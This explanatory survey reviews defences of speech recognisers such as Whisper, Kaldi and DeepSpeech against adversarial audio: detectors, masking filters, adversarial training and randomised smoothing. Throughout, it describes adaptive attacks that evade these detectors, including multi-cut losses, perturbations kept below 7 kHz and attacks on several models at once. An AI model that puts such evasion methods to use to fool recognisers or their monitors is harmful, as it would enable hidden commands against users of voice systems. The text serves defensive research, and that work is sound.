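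The researchers measured the detector by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it rates a randomly chosen altered clip as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The detector scored 0.93 on audiobook recordings and 0.94 on Common Voice, and it caught all the CommanderSong clips they tried. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) described the detector as the only method designed specifically to detect adversarial audio.

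Yang and colleagues tried to defeat their own test in three ways. Perturbing only the first half of the recording produced the target sentence in 2% of attempts. Perturbing the two halves separately and joining them failed because the joined recording gave a different transcript. The third attack jointly minimised the loss for the whole recording and for its first half. This reduced the AUC to 0.61 when the detector also cut the recording in half, but the AUC was 0.89 when it cut at a random point. They concluded that a random cut made the test robust.

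*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) then attacked this randomised version. According to *WaveGuard*, the attack included several cuts in the loss, fooled the detector every time and needed very little extra perturbation. Yang and colleagues had already tried a similar attack with three cuts, but it lowered the AUC only to 0.79 against a random cut. Their approach was right but their attack was too weak, which is a reason for caution about any defence that only its own designers have attacked.

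The test can also miss an attack that was not adapted to evade it. The short sound that silences Whisper comes before the speech, so it is present in the first half as well as in the whole recording. Both transcripts should therefore be empty and agree.

### Asking a second recogniser

Another possible way to detect the perturbation is to run the recording through two different recognisers. Targeted perturbations rarely transfer between recognisers, so the one that wasn't attacked should return roughly what the speaker said, and the two transcripts would differ greatly.

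Comparing two recognisers' transcripts may fail to reveal an attack if the recognisers share an origin, because in the transfer results described earlier, perturbations computed on a public model remained effective on private models derived from it. Attacks that rebuild the speech also caused many errors on unrelated models. Two recognisers that are both wrong would probably disagree, but they also disagree on noisy recordings and unusual accents when there is no attack. The alarm threshold therefore has to be higher for difficult speech, so an attack on such speech can cause more disagreement without being detected.

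An adaptive attacker who knows both models can add their losses together, as the attack on WaveGuard did for two versions of a recording. Fooling several models at once can be hard even when they are related, as Raina and colleagues found when they tried to silence several versions of Whisper with one audio segment. However, their segment had to work on any speech, and it is easier to perturb a single known recording. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* concludes from its study of image classifiers that combinations of weak defences still appear weak.

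### Looking for energy in the high bands

The detectors described so far test how the recogniser responds. Other detectors examine only the audio, and many of these check the high frequencies, where perturbations tend to be easier to spot.

Chen's detector for speaker verification is among the simplest. It divides a recording into short frames, adds up the energy above 7 kHz in each and keeps the lowest value. The quietest frame usually falls in a pause, where an ordinary recording has very little energy at these frequencies. The detector flags a recording if its value is more than three standard deviations above the average for trusted recordings. Against one existing attack, FAKEBOB, it raised no false alarms and missed at most 0.053% of the altered clips. It took about 3.4 milliseconds per clip.

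Chen also considered two adaptive attacks. In one, the attacker makes the perturbation quieter, but this weakens the attack and makes it easier to disrupt with random noise. In the other, the attacker leaves the quietest frame unperturbed. Chen suggests using the second-quietest frame instead, but the attacker can then leave two frames unperturbed. A more serious threat is a perturbation with no energy above 7 kHz. Several existing attacks on speech recognisers work below 4 kHz, and this detector would miss them. The method also assumes that the suspect recording was originally about as free of noise as the trusted ones, so a microphone with a constant hiss could cause a false alarm.

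Nielsen and Tan trained a neural network to detect altered half-second blocks of audio. They compared the usual mel filters with inverted ones, which have the finest resolution at high frequencies. They used two sets of recordings, one with examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech and the other with examples from a black-box attack on a single-word recogniser. The table gives the AUC.

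| Trained on | Tested on | Mel filters | Inverted mel filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box attack | White-box attack | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Black-box attack | Black-box attack | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| White-box attack | Black-box attack | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Black-box attack | White-box attack | 0.53 | 0.67 |

The inverted filters helped in every case, but a detector trained on the black-box attack was poor at recognising the other attack. The researchers think the black-box perturbations may be more audible and so easier to detect. A detector trained on them may then miss subtler ones. Training on both attacks gave an AUC of 0.99 for the inverted filters, but a defender cannot train on attacks that do not exist yet.

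Detection worked better on pauses than on speech. With inverted filters, detectors trained and tested on pauses had an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.94 for speech. Background noise fills the pauses and covers the perturbation, and Nielsen and Tan found that it can greatly reduce detection in settings such as a café, a bus or a kitchen. Noise also makes attacks less likely to succeed, so some of the missed clips may have been harmless. All their altered recordings came from existing collections, whose makers had not tried to avoid a detector, so the results do not show how well the filters would work against an adaptive attack.

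### False alarms when attacks are rare

Bai and colleagues also used purification to detect attacks on speaker verification, by measuring how much it changed the system's score. Their best version caught 96.6% of altered recordings, with false alarms on 1% of normal ones. If attacks are rare, though, almost all of a detector's alarms can be false even when it has high accuracy in a balanced test. Bai and colleagues did not report an adaptive attack on this detector.

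Suppose a slightly better detector catches 99% of attacks and also flags 1% of normal clips. If one clip in 100,000 is an attack, 10 million clips include 100 attacks, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises 99,999 false alarms on the 9,999,900 normal clips. Only 99 of its 100,098 alarms are correct, or about one in a thousand.

Catching the last 1% of attacks would hardly change this figure. It depends mainly on the false-alarm rate, which would have to fall to about one in 100,000 before half of the alarms were correct. Raising the alarm threshold lowers that rate but lets more attacks through. A false alarm on 1% of clips may be tolerable if the system only asks the user to confirm an unusual command, but probably not if it refuses the command or alerts a security team.

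Yang and colleagues, as well as Nielsen and Tan, used AUC, which averages over all possible thresholds and does not show how a detector performs at such low false-alarm rates. Small tests cannot show this either. *WaveGuard* used 100 normal recordings, and a detector that raises no alarms on them could still have a false-alarm rate of about 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would require about 300,000 normal recordings without a false alarm.

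## Can the recogniser itself be made resistant?

Purifiers and detectors leave the recogniser unchanged, but three other defences alter its input, its training or how it produces a transcript. The first removes sounds that people cannot hear and trains the recogniser on the rest. Adversarial training adds altered recordings, with their correct transcripts, to the training data. Randomised smoothing transcribes many noisy copies of a recording and combines the results by voting. All three address faint perturbations in the audible band, not spoken commands sent by ultrasound.

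### Removing what people cannot hear

*Dompteur*, by Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), starts from the view that no defence can stop every attack, because an attacker can always replace the recording with a spoken command. The researchers tried instead to force perturbations into the range people can hear.

One filter computes the level of the recording at each time and frequency and sets every entry at or below the masking threshold to zero. Raising the threshold by a margin in decibels makes the filter remove more. A second filter removes everything outside 200 to 7,000 Hz. Researchers then trained Kaldi from scratch on 81 hours of filtered recordings of newspaper text read aloud.

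For the adaptive attack, they extended Schönherr and colleagues' earlier method so that its gradients passed through both filters. They tried to make the recogniser transcribe 50 recordings, each about five seconds long, as "send secret financial report". They used four step sizes and kept the quietest success for each recording. The last column gives the SNR averaged over short stretches of the successful examples, and a negative figure means the perturbation had more power than the speech.

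| Filtering | WER on normal speech | Successful attacks | Segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (attack without masking) | 5.90% | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| None (attack with masking) | 5.90% | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Margin of 0 dB | 6.10% | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Margin of 6 dB | 6.45% | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Margin of 9 dB | 6.68% | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Margin of 12 dB | 7.37% | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
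| Margin of 14 dB | 7.83% | 0 of 50 | – |

The paper's main claim is that the defence makes perturbations 24 dB louder, the difference between 8.7 and −15.6 dB, but the second figure is an average of only two successful attacks. With no margin, the attack succeeded every time and the perturbation was only about 5 dB louder than the masked one. Removing only inaudible sound therefore gave little protection, and the strong results came from margins that also remove audible sound.

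One reason may be that the filter tests the combined sound, not the perturbation alone. In the earlier example, a 96 dB tone had a masking threshold of 88 dB at its own frequency. A perturbation of 76 dB at that frequency should be inaudible, but it can change the tone's amplitude by up to 10%. The altered tone is still well above 88 dB, so the filter lets the change through.

The attack may also have been weaker than it could be. The filter gives a removed entry a gradient of zero, so the gradient doesn't show that raising the entry above the threshold would stop the filter from removing it. Rounding hides useful changes from an attacker in the same way. Larger steps can jump over the threshold, and at a margin of 6 dB the attack succeeded 43 times with the largest step size and 10 times with the smallest. An attack that estimated the missing gradients might do better at 12 or 14 dB.

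In the listening test, 355 people recruited online rated the quality of six versions of each clip. These were the original, a deliberately noisy version, an adversarial example that fooled ordinary Kaldi, and three computed against the filtered recogniser with margins of 0, 6 and 12 dB. The ratings differed widely, and the researchers concluded that people could clearly hear the attacks on the filtered recogniser. Their main statistical test is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compared all six versions together and the noisy one alone would have produced a significant difference. But in a further analysis, the version people heard explained 82% of the variation in ratings of speech, which would be unlikely if only the noisy one stood out. The researchers had also chosen the cleanest examples available at 12 dB, which made the test harder for their defence.

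Tests with the filter also suggest why recognisers are vulnerable. Ordinary Kaldi's WER rose from 5.90% to 8.74% on filtered recordings, so it had apparently been using sounds below the masking threshold. Part of the rise may have come from the gaps in the filtered sound, which were absent from its training data. The recogniser trained on filtered speech did almost as well on unfiltered speech, with a WER of 6.33%, compared with 6.10% on filtered speech.

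Limiting the frequency range protected the recogniser much less than the margin did. With a range of 300–7,000 Hz and no masking filter, 18 of 20 attacks succeeded at an SNR of 7.8 dB. Narrowing the range to 500–3,000 Hz still let 12 of 20 succeed, at 7.4 dB, and raised the WER on normal speech to 7.09%. The attacker put more of the perturbation into the remaining frequencies.

### Training on the worst perturbation

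Adversarial training solves two optimisation problems, one inside the other:

minimise over θ: 𝔼[ max over δ of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ] such that the peak of δ ≤ ε

Here θ is the recogniser's parameters, y is the correct transcript, and 𝔼 is the average over the training recordings. The inner problem is an untargeted attack that keeps the recogniser fixed and searches for the perturbation that makes the correct transcript least likely. The outer problem keeps that perturbation fixed and adjusts the recogniser to transcribe the altered recording correctly. The adjusted recogniser has different weak points, so training must repeat the attack for every batch of recordings.

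This is slow, because each step of the attack needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. In *TransferBreaker*, which trained the medium-sized Whisper on one graphics card, ten attack steps per batch raised the time for one training pass over 30 hours of Polish speech from 0.42 to 2.91 hours. At that rate, one pass over the 680,000 hours used to train the original Whisper would take the card about 7.5 years instead of 1.1. The researchers used the method only for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a much smaller set of recordings.

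The inner problem is also larger for sequences. An image classifier picks one label, while Whisper picks from more than 50,000 tokens at every step, and an early mistake can cause errors in the rest of the transcript. Given a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late, one attacked Whisper model returned a subtitle credit and a message thanking the viewer for watching. CTC models more often broke words into misspelt fragments. Training has to prevent all these failures without making the recogniser worse at normal speech.

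*TransferBreaker* is also the name of a variant designed for private models that organisations derive from public ones. Half of its training perturbations come from the frozen public model, the one an outsider would attack. The rest combine gradients from both models. An additional loss term keeps the private model's internal representation of an altered recording close to the public model's representation of the original. The table gives WERs under untargeted attacks with an SNR of 27 dB.

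| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial training | *TransferBreaker* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speech | 16.4% | 20.3% | 18.9% |
| Attack computed on the public model | 92.6% | 42.8% | 27.8% |
| Attack computed on the attacker's own defended copy | – | 45.0% | 43.1% |
| Attack computed on the private model itself | – | 54–62% | 54–61% |

The first two rows average results over four models and three languages. The third covers three models and two languages, and the last gives the range over two models and two languages. The researchers trained each model only once, so a two-point difference like the one in the third row may be due to chance.

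*TransferBreaker* protects well against an attacker who has only the public model. Most of its advantage over ordinary adversarial training disappears once the attacker knows the defence and trains a similar copy. Neither method keeps accuracy close to normal when the attacker has the private model's parameters. All these attacks only had to cause errors. Nobody tested whether an attacker could still make the recogniser output a chosen sentence, which would be harder.

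Training against perturbations also made the *TransferBreaker* models more robust to background voices. Babble raised their word error rate by 1 to 4 percentage points, compared with 3 to 10 for models with ordinary fine-tuning.

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports much better results for adversarial training on Whisper small. Four versions of the method raised the WER on normal speech from 4.75% to about 5.8% and cut the WER under a standard gradient attack from 61% to between 8% and 10%. The short segment that silences Whisper lost almost all its effect. But the researchers computed every attack on the original Whisper small, then played it to the retrained versions. The low figures therefore show that those perturbations no longer transfer to the retrained models, which may still have weak points of their own. The attack that rebuilds the speech also came from the original model but remained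 effective, as described earlier.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing came from image classification. The defender adds different random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise is much stronger than the perturbation, the noisy copies of an altered recording are almost the same as those of the original, so the most common answer should rarely change.

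The method is difficult to apply to speech because recognisers make more mistakes in noise and because transcripts are hard to vote on. Noisy copies of a long sentence rarely give an entirely correct transcript, and the incorrect ones differ in many ways. Olivier and Raj found in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) that 100 noisy copies typically gave 100 different transcripts, so a vote on whole sentences would have no winner.

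They voted on words instead, using ROVER, a program from 1997 for combining the outputs of different recognisers. Suppose three noisy copies give these transcripts:

- open a front door
- open the font door
- open the front

ROVER aligns the words using their timing and the fewest edits needed to match them. Where a transcript has no word, it leaves an empty place, so it can handle transcripts of different lengths. It then takes the most frequent entry at each position, which gives "open the front door", although none of the three transcripts was right.

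Olivier and Raj tested this on DeepSpeech 2, adding noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.01 or 0.02. They also briefly trained the recogniser on noisy speech. The table gives the WER without an attack, which was 9.7% when no noise was added.

| Method | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| One noisy copy | 27% | 63% |
| Vote on whole sentences, 100 copies | 27% | 69% |
| Vote on words, 16 copies | 20% | 50% |
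| Training on noise, one copy | 11% | 16% |
| Training on noise, vote on words, 16 copies | 9% | 12% |

Training on noise mattered more than voting, which hardly helped under attack. At σ = 0.01, an untargeted attack with an SNR of 30 dB gave a WER of 46% without voting and 43% with it. At 25 dB, the WER was 57% without voting and 59% with it.

Olivier and Raj used adaptive attacks, averaging each gradient over 16 random draws of the noise, as an attacker who knew about the defence would. To force a chosen sentence, they needed a perturbation loud enough to lower the SNR to 27 dB against the ordinary recogniser, 14 dB against the defence at σ = 0.01 and 8 dB at σ = 0.02. The perturbation at 8 dB has about nine times the amplitude of the one at 27 dB and is plainly audible.

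The paper claims robustness to all attacks that use inaudible noise, but its own untargeted results do not support this. At 35 dB, which the researchers consider hard to hear, the attack raised the WER from 14% to 34% at σ = 0.02. The ordinary recogniser's WER was higher, at 63%, but an error rate of about one word in three still leaves a transcript badly damaged.

### What the guarantee covers

Smoothing can also provide a guarantee, called a certificate, that holds against every perturbation below a certain size, however the attacker computes it. For a classifier whose most common answer has a probability of at least p among the noisy copies, the answer cannot change as long as the length of the perturbation is less than

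R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The length is the square root of the sum of the squared samples. A share p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. The formula follows from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the correct answer from the wrong ones and the attacker pushes straight towards it. Only the part of the noise that points in that direction matters. If 90% of the copies are on the correct side, the boundary is 1.28σ away, and a shorter push leaves more than half of them there. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) gives a version that also uses the runner-up's probability and can allow a slightly larger radius.

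For σ = 0.01 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed radius is about 0.013. One second of speech has 16,000 samples, so a perturbation of 0.001 on each (about 33 units in a 16-bit file) has a length of 0.001 × √16,000, or about 0.13. That is ten times the radius, although the perturbation is quieter than most that Carlini and Wagner produced.

The guarantee does not cover attacks that exceed the radius, though they may still fail. But it is hard to certify a radius large enough to cover the attacks described earlier. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, certified a model that recognises single spoken words, using 10,000 noisy copies per clip. At σ = 0.01, the model gave a correct answer with some guarantee for 92.65% of clips, and the median radius was 0.032. That radius covers perturbations with an SNR of at least about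 72 dB, while most of the attacks have SNRs of 40 dB or less.

A better classifier would barely have improved that median. A radius of 3.2σ is the most that 10,000 votes can establish at the chosen confidence level, so for at least half of the clips every copy must have received the same label. A million votes would raise the limit only to about 4.35σ. For a one-second clip, a radius of 3.2σ means the added noise is about 32 dB louder than the loudest perturbation the guarantee covers. To certify against perturbations 30 dB quieter than the speech, the defender would have to add noise slightly louder than the speech. For a ten-second clip, the gap between the noise and the perturbation grows by 10 dB.

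The norm of a perturbation is also a poor measure of how audible it is. A change hidden under a loud vowel can have the same norm as a hiss in a pause. Delaying a recording by a single sample, or resynthesising the speech, can produce a perturbation with a very large norm while changing almost nothing for a listener.

Park and colleagues add that a certificate applies only to the representation of the sound to which the noise was added. Adding noise to a log-mel spectrogram gives a certificate for changes to the spectrogram, and there is no simple way to convert this into a range of waveforms. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) has a similar limit, because it adds noise to a compressed representation of the sound. Its training method adapts the noise to each frame, which invalidates the proof, so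 its certificate applies to a separate version with fixed noise.

For full transcripts, Olivier and Raj reduced the problem to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the transcript of a noisy copy is within 20% WER of a reference sentence. If the answer is yes with probability p, it remains yes for more than half of the noisy copies within the same radius R. The reference is the recogniser's own output, so the guarantee covers stability, not accuracy. They computed no such certificates because each sentence would have needed tens of thousands of transcriptions.

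### Accuracy, cost and size

The table compares the strongest settings with reasonable accuracy. The last column refers to tests in which the attacker knew the defended recogniser.

| Defence | WER on normal speech | Extra cost | Largest recogniser tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking filter, 12 dB margin | 5.90% → 7.37% | training from scratch | Kaldi, 81 hours of speech |
| Adversarial training | 16.4% → 20.3% | about 7 times the training time | Whisper medium |
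| Smoothing with noise training, σ = 0.02 | 9.7% → 12% | 16 transcriptions per recording | DeepSpeech 2 |

The masking filter and adversarial training each increased errors on normal speech by about a quarter. The similarity is partly a coincidence, since a different margin or noise level would change the figures, and the tests used different recordings. The defences cannot be ranked by their attack results, because the tests of the masking filter used a targeted attack and those of adversarial training used an untargeted one, at different levels of loudness.

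Only adversarial training has results on recognisers about as large as today's. Besides Whisper medium, the *TransferBreaker* tests included a recent large version of Whisper and a model with about a billion parameters, but only against attacks made with the public model or, for the second, with a defended copy. There seems to be no published test of the masking filter on a model like Whisper, or of word voting against an adaptive attack on such a model. Repeating the filter's training from scratch would be expensive. Larger versions of Whisper make far fewer errors in noise than DeepSpeech 2, so smoothing might reduce their accuracy less, though each of the 16 transcriptions would take more computing.
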